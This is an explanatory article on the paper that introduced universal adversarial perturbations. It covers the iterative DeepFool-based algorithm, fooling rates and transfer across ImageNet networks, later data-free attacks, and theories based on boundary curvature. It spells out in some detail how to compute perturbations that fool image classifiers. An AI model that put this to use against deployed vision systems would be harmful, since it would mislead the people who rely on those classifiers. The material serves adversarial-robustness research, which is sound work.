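# The 2017 paper that introduced universal adversarial perturbations

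## The question the paper asked and the algorithm it used

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) is a computer vision paper by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard, of EPFL in Switzerland and ENS de Lyon in France. It concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one category from a fixed list. The authors showed that adding the same faint pattern to every photograph changes the category a classifier assigns to most of them. They posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 26 October 2016 and published it in 2017 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

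A classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 255. That makes roughly 150,000 numbers, so the picture can be treated as a single point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifiers in the paper are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations. A training procedure adjusts the constants in these calculations until the outputs match the labels that people have given to a large collection of pictures, in this case ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. The network computes a score for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score.

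The labels therefore divide the space into regions, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. Changing pixel values moves the point, and if the point crosses a boundary, its label changes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make this happen.

### What researchers knew by 2016

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that the boundaries between labels lie surprisingly close to ordinary pictures. They took a picture and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, label a random selection of photographs it had classified correctly as ostriches, with a typical change of about 0.65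 percent of the pixel range. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

Each of these perturbations was specific to one image, so a new image needed a new search. But networks not used in the search also misclassified some of the altered images, an effect now known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 100 units caused a 6.6 percent error rate in a network with two layers of 200 units, and digits altered to fool the larger network caused a 20.3 percent error rate in the smaller one. These rates are modest, but larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Transfer also occurred when the two networks had been trained on separate sets of digits.

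In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a network's score behaves much like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Changing each of n values by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n, even though no value changes by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea to real networks, replacing the long search with a single gradient calculation. It computes the gradient, meaning the direction in which the network's training error rises fastest, keeps only the plus or minus sign for each pixel value, and multiplies by ε.

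On this account, the direction of the change is what matters and the weights are the same for every picture, so one change should work on many pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues drew that conclusion themselves, writing in their closing summary that "adversarial perturbations generalize across different clean examples" (clean examples are unaltered pictures). The idea was therefore in print almost two years before the 2016 paper.

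They only remarked on this, though, and did not test one fixed pattern on a large set of photographs. The closest experiment in their paper used a simple two-label model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, where a pattern made from the signs of the model's weights raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. That pattern is not universal, because an attacker has to add it to the pictures of one digit and subtract it from the pictures of the other. Adding it to every picture would push them all towards the same label, and the pictures that already belonged there would still be classified correctly.

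The 2016 paper cites Goodfellow and colleagues for their one-step method and doesn't mention their remark that perturbations carry over between clean images, but it does test the idea. On CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the researchers computed a perturbation for one randomly picked image, using either the fast gradient sign method or their own method, and added it to other images. It changed far fewer labels than a universal perturbation of the same length. Perturbations do carry over between clean images, but finding one that carries over well requires a search.

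### Two conditions on one pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote the search down as two conditions on a perturbation v:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Here x is an image, v is a list of numbers of the same length as x, and k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x. The distribution of natural images is μ, and P is the probability over a random draw from it. The only difference from the earlier work is that v does not depend on x, so an attacker who has v can use it on a new image just by adding it.

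The first condition keeps v small. The norm ‖v‖ₚ measures the size of v, and p determines which norm is used. The paper uses the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of v, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The bound on the norm is ξ, which the paper sets at 2,000 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. According to the published version of *Universal adversarial perturbations*, an average ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250, so each bound is about 4 percent of the picture's corresponding norm.

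The second condition says that v must change the label of most images. The share of images whose label changes is the fooling rate, and δ is the share that may keep their label. (The paper describes δ as quantifying the desired fooling rate, which is easy to misread. The target is 1 − δ, so δ = 0.2 asks for 80 percent.)

Neither condition includes the correct label. The fooling rate measures how often the perturbation changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was right, so it differs from the loss in accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 photographs correctly, and v changes 80 of the labels: 60 that were right and 20 that were wrong. Suppose also that 5 of those 20 change to the correct label. The fooling rate is 80 percent, while accuracy falls 55 points, from 70 percent to 15 percent (the 10 correct labels that v didn't change plus the 5 that became correct).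 The difference matters because networks of that period made many mistakes even on unperturbed images. CaffeNet's ordinary error rate on ImageNet was 42.6 percent.

### DeepFool, the step inside the algorithm

The algorithm builds v out of image-specific perturbations, which it computes with a method that three of the four authors had published a year before. That method, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), aims to approximate the smallest perturbation that changes a single image's label.

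With two labels and a linear classifier, the problem has an exact answer. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, with one label where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface f = 0, and the shortest way to it is the perpendicular:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, this gives r = (−1.2, −1.6), a step of length 2 that brings the score to zero.

A deep network has many boundaries, and they curve. DeepFool treats them as flat for the moment. At the current point it replaces every label's score by its linear approximation, using the gradient, and then estimates the distance to each rival label k as

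|f_k − f_c| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_c‖

where f_c is the score of the current label and ∇ denotes a gradient. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two scores, and the bottom is the rate at which a well-aimed step closes it. The nearest boundary need not belong to the label with the second-highest score, since a wider gap can close faster. DeepFool steps to the nearest of these flat approximations and checks the label. If the label has not changed, it draws up new approximations at the new point and steps again. At the end it multiplies the total by 1.02, because the steps tend to stop exactly on the boundary and the perturbation has to end up on the far side.

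DeepFool needs only two steps on average, according to a poster reproduced in the slides for Frossard's talk at Google in Zurich, *Robustness of classifiers* (2017). A single step of any length fails almost half the time, so the curvature matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged in the DeepFool paper that the method is greedy and may miss the true minimum, but it gets much closer than the fast gradient sign method. On CaffeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation had 0.27 percent of the length of the image, against 3.5 percent for fast gradient sign.

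The authors chose DeepFool for the universal algorithm because it was efficient. They worked with 10,000 images, and one pass through them may call the inner method once per image. On a small network for thumbnail-sized pictures, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the search of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50. At those speeds, 10,000 calls would take roughly three hours with DeepFool and nearly six days with the other search.

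### The loop

The universal algorithm, Algorithm 1 in the paper, takes a set X of sample images, a classifier, a norm bound ξ and a value of δ.

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x in X. If v already changes its label, leave v alone and go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise run DeepFool from the point x + v, and so find the smallest extra step Δv that changes the label of x.
4. Add Δv to v. If the sum breaks the norm bound, replace it by the nearest point that satisfies the bound.
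5. After a full pass through X, compute the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached 1 − δ. If not, make another pass.

Step 3 starts the search at x + v rather than x, so it finds only the extra change v needs to fool the classifier on that image. If v then lies outside the ball of allowed perturbations around zero, step 4 projects it onto the nearest point in the ball. Under the ℓ2 norm, this shrinks v to length ξ without changing its direction. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a cube, and the projection clips each coordinate to the range [−ξ, ξ]. Step 3 always minimizes the ℓ2 norm of the extra change, even when the bound is on the ℓ∞ norm.

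An invented example with two images and two pixel values shows what the projection can do. The perturbation v fools image 1 when v's first coordinate reaches 0.8, and image 2 when v's second coordinate reaches 0.8. The bound on v uses the ℓ2 norm.

With ξ = 1.2, the algorithm first adds the step (0.8, 0) to fool the classifier on image 1, so v = (0.8, 0). This brings image 2 no closer to being misclassified, so the algorithm adds (0, 0.8). Now v = (0.8, 0.8), and its length, 1.13, is within the bound. The algorithm stops because v fools the classifier on both images.

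With ξ = 1, the same two steps lead to the same point, but its length of 1.13 now exceeds the limit. The projection shrinks v to (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither image, although the previous value, (0.8, 0), fooled one of them. An update can therefore lower the fooling rate, in this case from 50 percent to zero. A lower target would not have preserved the better v, because the algorithm checks the fooling rate only at the end of each pass and does not store the best v.

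More passes do not help here either. The update for image 1 raises the first coordinate back to 0.8, the projection shrinks the result to (0.75, 0.66), and the update for image 2 then moves v in a different direction. v settles into alternating between roughly (0.74, 0.68) and (0.68, 0.74) for as long as the program runs, and never again fools the classifier on either image. The failure depends on the choice of norm as well as the size of the bound, because an ℓ∞ bound of 1 would have allowed (0.8, 0.8) without any change.

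So the procedure is not guaranteed to work, and the paper does not prove that it converges. Kühne and Tödtli, who tried to reproduce the results in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), also note that scaling v back can undo earlier successes. Whether the loop works depends on the images. If a third image in the example needed a first coordinate of only 0.7, the step for image 1 would fool it too. A small v can fool thousands of photographs only if a great many of them can be fooled by steps in the same directions. The loop reached high fooling rates on the ImageNet networks of 2012 to 2015, so *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* goes on to look for shared geometry. Later researchers mostly replaced the loop with gradient steps on batches of images.

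### Settings, code and the order of the images

The authors released MATLAB and Python programs and ready-made perturbations for several networks in a repository also called *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). Anyone can try the published patterns without running the algorithm. Running it is harder because the paper gives no numerical value for δ, which determines when the loop should stop.

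Kühne and Tödtli had no clear stopping rule, so they reported their results after 20 passes, with at most 10 DeepFool steps per image and the overshoot of 2 percent. The released code has one more setting that the paper leaves out, the number of rival labels whose boundaries DeepFool examines. They lacked the computing power to check all 1,000 ImageNet labels for every image, but found that checking more labels usually raised the fooling rate. They tried five networks, all designed in 2015 or earlier. Their patterns looked like the published ones, but the fooling rates were lower on four of the networks, and they could not say which setting was responsible.

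The algorithm allows some variation between runs by design. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explicitly sought a sufficiently small perturbation, not the smallest one, so ξ = 10 is a size at which the attack works but not necessarily the smallest that would work. The result also depends on the order of the images, since each step starts from the v produced by the previous steps. For GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google, the authors shuffled X five times and obtained five different perturbations. These look similar in texture but are close to perpendicular as directions in the space of images. The normalised inner product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, did not exceed 0.1 for any pair.

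## How often the perturbation fooled ImageNet networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on six networks that were well known in 2016. Besides CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, they used ResNet-152, a 2015 network from Microsoft. They also used three networks that an Oxford group had published in 2014: VGG-F, a small, fast network built much like CaffeNet, and the deeper VGG-16 and VGG-19. The numbers in the names are layer counts. All six are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and were trained on the ImageNet training set.

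For each network, the authors computed v from 10,000 training images, an average of ten per label. They then added v to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which had not been used to compute v, and counted how many predicted labels changed. They did this under both norm bounds, 10 for ℓ∞ and 2,000 for ℓ2. The table gives the fooling rates in percent for these networks, which date from 2012 to 2015.

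| Network | ℓ∞: the 10,000 search images | ℓ∞: validation images | ℓ2: the 10,000 search images | ℓ2: validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 |

The perturbation v fooled the networks at almost the same rate on new images as on the 10,000 used to find it. The largest gap was 2.4 percentage points, for VGG-19 under the ℓ2 norm, so v works on photographs in general. Random noise with the same ℓ2 norm changed only about 10 percent of CaffeNet's labels.

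Both bounds are about 4 percent of a picture's norm, but the ℓ∞ bound allows a longer perturbation. Changing all of the roughly 150,000 pixel values by 10 gives an ℓ2 length of about 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 limit. CaffeNet and VGG-F were fooled more often under ℓ∞, as the extra length would suggest, but the rate for VGG-16 was 12 points higher under ℓ2. The ℓ2 bound lets an attacker change some pixels by much more than 10, which seems to have helped more than extra length on the deeper networks. Later researchers mostly kept the ℓ∞ bound of 10, which *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes as a popular choice.

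The authors overstate what the rates mean for a single picture. They write that, for CaffeNet and VGG-F, adding v to any natural image in the validation set fools the classifier "more than 9 times out of 10". But v is fixed and the network always gives the same answer for the same input, so a given photograph either changes its label or keeps it. On CaffeNet, about 46,650 of the 50,000 photographs changed labels, and the other 3,350 would keep theirs however often an attacker tried the same v. The 93.3 percent rate is the chance that v changes the label of a photograph picked at random.

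The evidence that people would barely notice the pattern is weaker. The authors included twelve altered photographs, eight from the validation set and four they took with a mobile phone, but they did not run a test with viewers. The phone photographs show that v can work on images from outside ImageNet, though there are only four.

### How many images the search needs, and of what kind

On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images changed the predicted label for more than 30 percent of the validation images. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so those 500 images included no examples of at least half of them.

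*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) gives fuller figures for three of the networks, all under the ℓ∞ bound of 10. The table shows fooling rates in percent on the validation set.

| Images in the search | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.3 | 38.8 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 52.3 | 43.6 | 37 |
| 2,000 | 61.8 | 51.2 | 49 |
| 4,000 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 78.8 |

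More images clearly help, but the last increase is oddly large. The fooling rate for CaffeNet rises 4 points between 2,000 and 4,000 images, then 38 points between 4,000 and 10,000. The bottom row matches the 2016 rates almost exactly, so it may come from the original runs and the other rows from new runs with different settings. Kühne and Tödtli had trouble matching the published rates, which makes this more plausible.

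A small replication gave a similar result on sample size. Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, attacked VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-16, after replacing its final layer to predict the 20 labels of VOC2012, a much smaller collection. Radji used 1,000 images, the ℓ2 bound of 2,000 and a target of 80 percent. The search stalled at 56 percent on those images, and the resulting pattern changed about 40 percent of the labels on the VOC2012 validation set. The 1,000 images came from that validation set, so the rate on new images was probably a little lower.

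Radji attributed the shortfall to the lack of images. The 16-point gap between the two rates supports this, since it nearly vanished with 10,000 images. VOC2012's coarser labels may also have mattered. A switch from one cat breed to another counts as a success for the attacker on ImageNet, which labels several breeds separately, but would not count on VOC2012, which has one label for all cats.

Later methods needed far fewer images. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) computed a perturbation for GoogLeNet from 32 images, which they rotated and flipped for variety. It changed 87.9 percent of the labels, compared with 78.9 percent for the original 2016 algorithm, which used 10,000 images and the same ℓ∞ bound. The need for thousands of images was therefore a weakness of the original algorithm.

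A universal perturbation's success also seems to depend heavily on the kind of picture used to compute it. Mopuri and colleagues ran the original algorithm against the ImageNet networks with photographs from Places-205, a collection of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. CaffeNet's fooling rate fell from 93.3 to 73.1 percent, and GoogLeNet's fell from 78.9 to 28.2 percent.

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, found much less dependence on the choice of pictures. They searched for a v that makes the network's output nearly the same whatever picture it is added to. When they replaced ImageNet pictures with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet dropped by only 0.2 points, to 90.3 percent. With 4,000 artificial pictures covering just four categories, it was still 86.7 percent. COCO is probably closer to ImageNet than Places-205 is, so the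 COCO and Places-205 results are not cleanly comparable, but similarity to ImageNet would not easily explain the result with artificial pictures.

The five GoogLeNet perturbations made by shuffling the images had inner products of at most 0.1 with one another. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.003, so the five patterns may be much more alike than chance would make them, which would fit their similar texture. An attacker can still make many different patterns for one network, and blocking one does not block the rest.

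### Transfer to other networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each ℓ∞ perturbation on the five networks they had not used to compute it. In the next table, each row is a perturbation, named after its source network, and each column is the network attacked. The entries are fooling rates in percent, again for networks from 2012 to 2015.

| Computed on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
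|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| VGG-F | 71.8 | 93.7 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| VGG-16 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

The authors highlight VGG-19, whose perturbation changed at least 53.6 percent of the labels on every other network. The minimum for VGG-16's perturbation was slightly higher, at 55.8 percent. These two perturbations transferred best. GoogLeNet's perturbation changed only 39 to 46 percent of labels on other networks, and those from VGG-F and CaffeNet passed 50 percent only on each other.

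The mean fooling rate over all 30 pairs of different networks is about 52 percent. The four highest rates are between closely related networks, VGG-F with CaffeNet and VGG-16 with VGG-19, each tested in both directions. Without those four pairs, the mean is 49 percent.

In the results section, the authors call their perturbations "to some extent, doubly-universal", meaning that they work across both images and networks. The introduction and conclusion omit "to some extent", and the conclusion adds that the perturbations are network-agnostic. *CaptionFool* (2026), a paper on attacks against image-captioning systems, still uses "doubly universal" without the qualification.

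The figures support only the qualified version of the claim. Under the paper's definition, a universal perturbation changes the label of most images, and only 13 of the 30 network pairs pass 50 percent. The transfer is still large. Even the weakest pair, at 39.2 percent, is far above what random noise achieves, although the algorithm does not optimize for a second network.

The authors also conclude that someone facing an unknown network could add VGG-19's perturbation and would probably succeed. That holds for the five networks they tried, but all five are convolutional and were trained on the same images. Mopuri and colleagues tested the 2016 perturbations on networks with the same design but trained on Places-205. The fooling rate fell by 19 percentage points on VGG-16 and 25 on GoogLeNet. It fell by 30 for CaffeNet's perturbation, although that one was tested on AlexNet, a slightly different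 network.

Radji's results are more encouraging for an attacker, because the published patterns for VGG-16 and VGG-19 worked nearly as well on the VOC2012 network as the pattern computed for that network. But Radji had retrained only the final layer, so the rest of the network still came from training on ImageNet.

### Later attacks at the same bound

Researchers have continued to attack these old networks with ξ = 10, so later methods can be compared with the original algorithm. Not all of them did better. In the figures Zhang and colleagues collected, a 2018 method called NAG, which trains a second network to produce perturbations, reached 77.6 percent on VGG-16, just under the original 78.3, although it did much better on GoogLeNet. A 2020 method that simply updates v by gradient steps on batches of images reached 94.3 percent on VGG-16.

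Zhang and colleagues say the original algorithm is weak because it processes one image at a time and relies on DeepFool, which is slow. They also cite work showing that a step gives better results if it is somewhat longer than DeepFool's but closer in direction to the perturbation built up so far.

*FG-UAP* reports some of the highest fooling rates on these networks. It attacks the features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. It searches for a v that makes the features of x + v point in as different a direction as possible from the features of x, and it doesn't need the correct labels. The paper does not make clear whether the images used for the search were kept separate from the test images.

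An attacker may have the network but none of the pictures it learned from. Mopuri and colleagues were the first to compute universal perturbations for this case. They fed the network v alone, with no photograph under it, and adjusted v so that the units in every convolutional layer responded as strongly as possible. Their loss function is

Loss = −log(l₁ · l₂ · … · l_K)

where lᵢ is the mean response in layer i and K is the number of layers. Multiplying the responses means that one quiet layer spoils the result, so the search has to disturb all of them. The idea is that when v later lies on top of a photograph, the spurious responses drown out the useful ones.

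Their method took 128 seconds for GoogLeNet, while the original algorithm took 13,781 seconds, almost four hours, on the same graphics card. Their perturbations were much weaker, though, with fooling rates between 44 and 56 percent on GoogLeNet and the two deeper VGG networks. Across 20 pairs drawn from five networks, their mean transfer rate was 41 percent, compared with 54 percent for the 2016 perturbations.

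By 2025 the data-free approach had overtaken the original. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) noticed that a network gives different labels to different parts of a universal perturbation. The network classified one of their perturbations as a safe, but classified smaller regions of it as brain coral or a puck.

They used regions of the perturbation v in place of photographs. At each step, the method adds random noise to the current v, cuts out random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles them, and adjusts v to raise the network's responses to them. It gives the most weight to the regions that v has disturbed least so far.

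The next table compares the main results at ξ = 10, in percent. The later researchers mostly attacked AlexNet instead of the CaffeNet used in the 2016 paper, and they often used newly trained copies of the other networks, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

| Method | Images in the search | AlexNet or CaffeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
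| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2016 | 10,000 from ImageNet | 93.3 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| *Dominant Patterns*, 2021 | 40,000 from ImageNet | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| *FG-UAP*, 2022 | ImageNet | 97.8 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 91.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Mopuri and colleagues, 2017 | none | 80.9 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 56.4 | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | none | 91.8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 81.4 | 85.7 | 90.0 |

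The 2025 method beats the original on four of the five networks without using photographs in its gradient steps. "None" in the table needs a small qualification, because Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of v to keep, and Lee and colleagues used ImageNet training images to help choose their settings.

Lee and colleagues' average of 89.95 percent is the highest among the data-free methods they compared. Their comparison does not include a method published the same year in Yan and Tian's *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (2025). Yan and Tian treat a network as a chain of linear and nonlinear steps. The nonlinear steps in these networks cannot enlarge a small difference between two inputs, so any growth must come from the linear steps. Each linear step stretches one direction most, and Yan and Tian search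 for a perturbation v that lines up with that direction at every layer. They also claim the best data-free results, and they report that the success rate fell by only 4 percent when the attacker knew half of the linear layers.

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, generated perturbations with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates and needs no gradients. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 69.8 to 40.6 percent, which implies a fooling rate of at least 29 percent. This result cannot go in the table because they did not measure the fooling rate itself, and they penalised large perturbations where the other methods set a hard limit of 10.

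Transfer between networks has improved as strikingly since 2016 as results on the source networks. Across the five networks in the table, the original perturbations have a mean transfer rate of 51 percent and exceed 50 percent on 9 of the 20 pairs. Those of Lee and colleagues average 70 percent and exceed 50 percent on 18 pairs, so "doubly universal" describes them much better than it did the original perturbations. *FG-UAP* is stronger on every source network but averages only 63 percent on the same pairs.

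Lee and colleagues then tested four other convolutional networks: DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Across the 12 pairs, a perturbation made for one network fooled the other 56 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual pairs ranging from 42 to 71 percent. Perturbations from convolutional networks transfer even less well to vision transformers, a newer design.

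## Why one perturbation works on most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to the shape of the decision boundary. In their view, the boundary runs in similar directions near different photographs, so one well-chosen step crosses it for most of them. As evidence, they report that on CaffeNet, a network with a 2012 design, the universal perturbation changed 85 percent of the labels at an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, while random noise changed 10 percent. They also tried replacing the search with two simpler perturbations, the sum of the image-specific perturbations for all the search images and the average ImageNet picture. Both did much worse than the universal perturbation at similar norms.

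### How far random noise has to go

Let ‖r‖ be the distance from an image to its nearest boundary. Random noise spreads its length over all d dimensions of the image space, so only about 1/√d of it points toward the boundary. The noise therefore needs a length of about √d‖r‖ to cross the boundary, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate at roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet pictures.

Each picture has about 150,000 numbers, so √d is about 390, which makes ‖r‖ about 50. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) reports a similar figure for AlexNet, where DeepFool's perturbations had a mean length of 64. The universal perturbation is therefore about 40 times as long as a typical image-specific one, and a tenth as long as the noise needed to have the same effect. Noise of length 2,000 moves a picture only about 5 units towards its nearest boundary.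 The 10 percent of pictures that it fools presumably lie unusually close to a boundary.

For one perturbation to work on most pictures, the directions from those pictures to their classification boundaries must overlap a great deal. Suppose instead that these directions were all perpendicular to one another, and that every picture lay 50 units from a flat boundary. Fooling n pictures would then take a step of 50 in each of n directions, for a total length of 50√n, so a perturbation of length 2,000 could fool only 1,600 pictures. The real one changed the labels of about 42,800 of the 50,000 validation pictures.

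### The matrix of boundary normals

To measure the overlap, the authors computed the image-specific perturbation r(x) for each of n validation images. This vector is a normal, meaning that it is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it crosses. They scaled each normal to length 1 and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix:

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

A singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions that best account for the columns, and each direction's singular value measures how much of the columns lies along it. For a linear classifier with two labels, all the normals lie on one line, so only one singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, while those for randomly drawn columns decline slowly. This suggests that most of CaffeNet's normals lie close to a subspace S with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

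Moosavi-Dezfooli and his colleagues then tested whether S matters for fooling the network. They drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the top 100 singular directions and added it to images that were not used to compute those directions. It changed nearly 38 percent of the labels, almost four times as many as ordinary noise.

This test is better evidence than the falling singular values. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the analysis on a network that recognizes spoken commands. In the frequency features that this network takes as input, the singular values fell quickly both for DeepFool perturbations and for random noise added to the recordings, so a fast decline can come from the way a system processes its input. In the fooling test, however, random vectors from the DeepFool subspace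 changed about 48 percent of the network's answers, while vectors from the noise subspace changed 17 percent.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38 and 85 percent to the search, which looks for the best direction in S instead of taking a random one. This is surely part of the explanation, but it requires S to contain a direction that works on most images, which a small subspace does not guarantee.

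Flat boundaries would explain the 38 percent quite well. If the normals lie within the 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 2,000 typically has a component of about 200 along any one of them. The vector changes the label if that component points towards the boundary and is larger than 50, which happens about 40 percent of the time. The rate cannot go much higher, because a random vector points away from the nearest boundary for half of the images. If the normals were scattered evenly through S, every vector in S would face the same limit, including the best one. To reach 85 percent, either the normals must point mostly to one side, or a perturbation must cross the boundary without heading for its nearest point.

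### Flat boundaries and curved ones

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) left the theory to future work. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and their two co-authors took it up a year later with Stefano Soatto of UCLA. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) proves one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones. Both theorems set the distance from every image to its boundary at 1 to simplify the formulas.

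The flat theorem assumes that the normals lie close to a subspace of m dimensions. Then there is a vector v of length at most

ρ = √(e·m) / (δ(1 − η))

such that either adding or subtracting v changes the label, for at least a share 1 − δ of images. Here e is 2.718, and η allows for the part of each normal that lies outside the subspace. The required length grows as √m, whereas for random noise it grows as √d. The choice between adding and subtracting is a real concession, because a universal perturbation has to work with one sign.

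For a linear classifier with L labels, the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, so the theorem guarantees a fairly small v. The authors concede that it only partly explains deep networks, whose m is typically larger than the number of labels. For δ = 0.15 and η = 0, the bound is about 11√m times the distance to the boundary. For CaffeNet, with a distance of 50 and m = 1,000, that comes to about 17,000, hardly better than noise. A bound of 2,000 would require m to be 13 or less. The bound may be loose, but as it stands it does not account for the 2016 result.

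The second theorem drops the assumption about normals and relies on curvature instead. A boundary has positive curvature when it bends around the image, like the wall of a round room around a person standing near it. Someone who walks parallel to a flat wall never reaches it, but in a round room the same walk ends at the wall in either direction. If the boundaries near most images bend this way along the same directions, one sideways step can cross them all, and its sign matters much less.

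The theorem needs two assumptions, each for almost all images:

- Out to a distance ρ from the image, the region with the image's label lies inside a quadratic surface, the simplest kind of curved surface.
- There is a subspace of m dimensions, the same one for all images, in which nearly all directions have positive curvature of at least κ. The share of exceptions is at most β. The curvature is that of the slice containing both the chosen direction and the image's normal.

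Then a single v, with no choice of sign, changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, and its length is at most

ρ = √(2 log(2/δ) / m) · (1/κ) + 1/√κ

The first term allows for directions that point partly away from the nearest boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random direction in a larger subspace has a smaller component along any one line. The second term is roughly the length of the sideways walk. The proof also shows that random vectors from the subspace should work as universal perturbations, which gives a way to construct them.

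If κ = 0.01, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 34 times the distance to the boundary. CaffeNet's perturbation was about 40 times that distance. These values are only illustrative, but they show that gentle curvature would be enough. The first assumption is more demanding, because the quadratic surface has to enclose the region dozens of times farther out than the nearest boundary point. Measuring the curvature at that point cannot establish this.

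The researchers tested the method on LeNet, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail images in ten classes. They took 100 training images and found the nearest boundary point for each. At each point they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary curves. They averaged the 100 Hessians and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. On validation images, the average curvature along these directions was also clearly positive.

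Random vectors from this subspace changed the labels of nearly 85 percent of the validation images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. The vectors were one fifth as long as random noise must be to fool most images, a smaller reduction than the factor of ten on CaffeNet. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels, as one would expect if half of them point the wrong way.

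Plots of slices of the decision boundary for CaffeNet and LeNet showed that it curved strongly around the images along the universal perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, but was nearly flat along random directions. That algorithm does not search for curvature. LeNet's curved subspace also overlapped with that of a second network, which could explain why universal perturbations transfer between networks.

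They concluded that curvature is the governing factor. Two of them, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, were more cautious in a later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020). They and their co-authors note that curved boundaries are not in general easier to attack than flat ones, since vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary. For neural networks, they describe only a correlation between curved directions and vulnerable ones.

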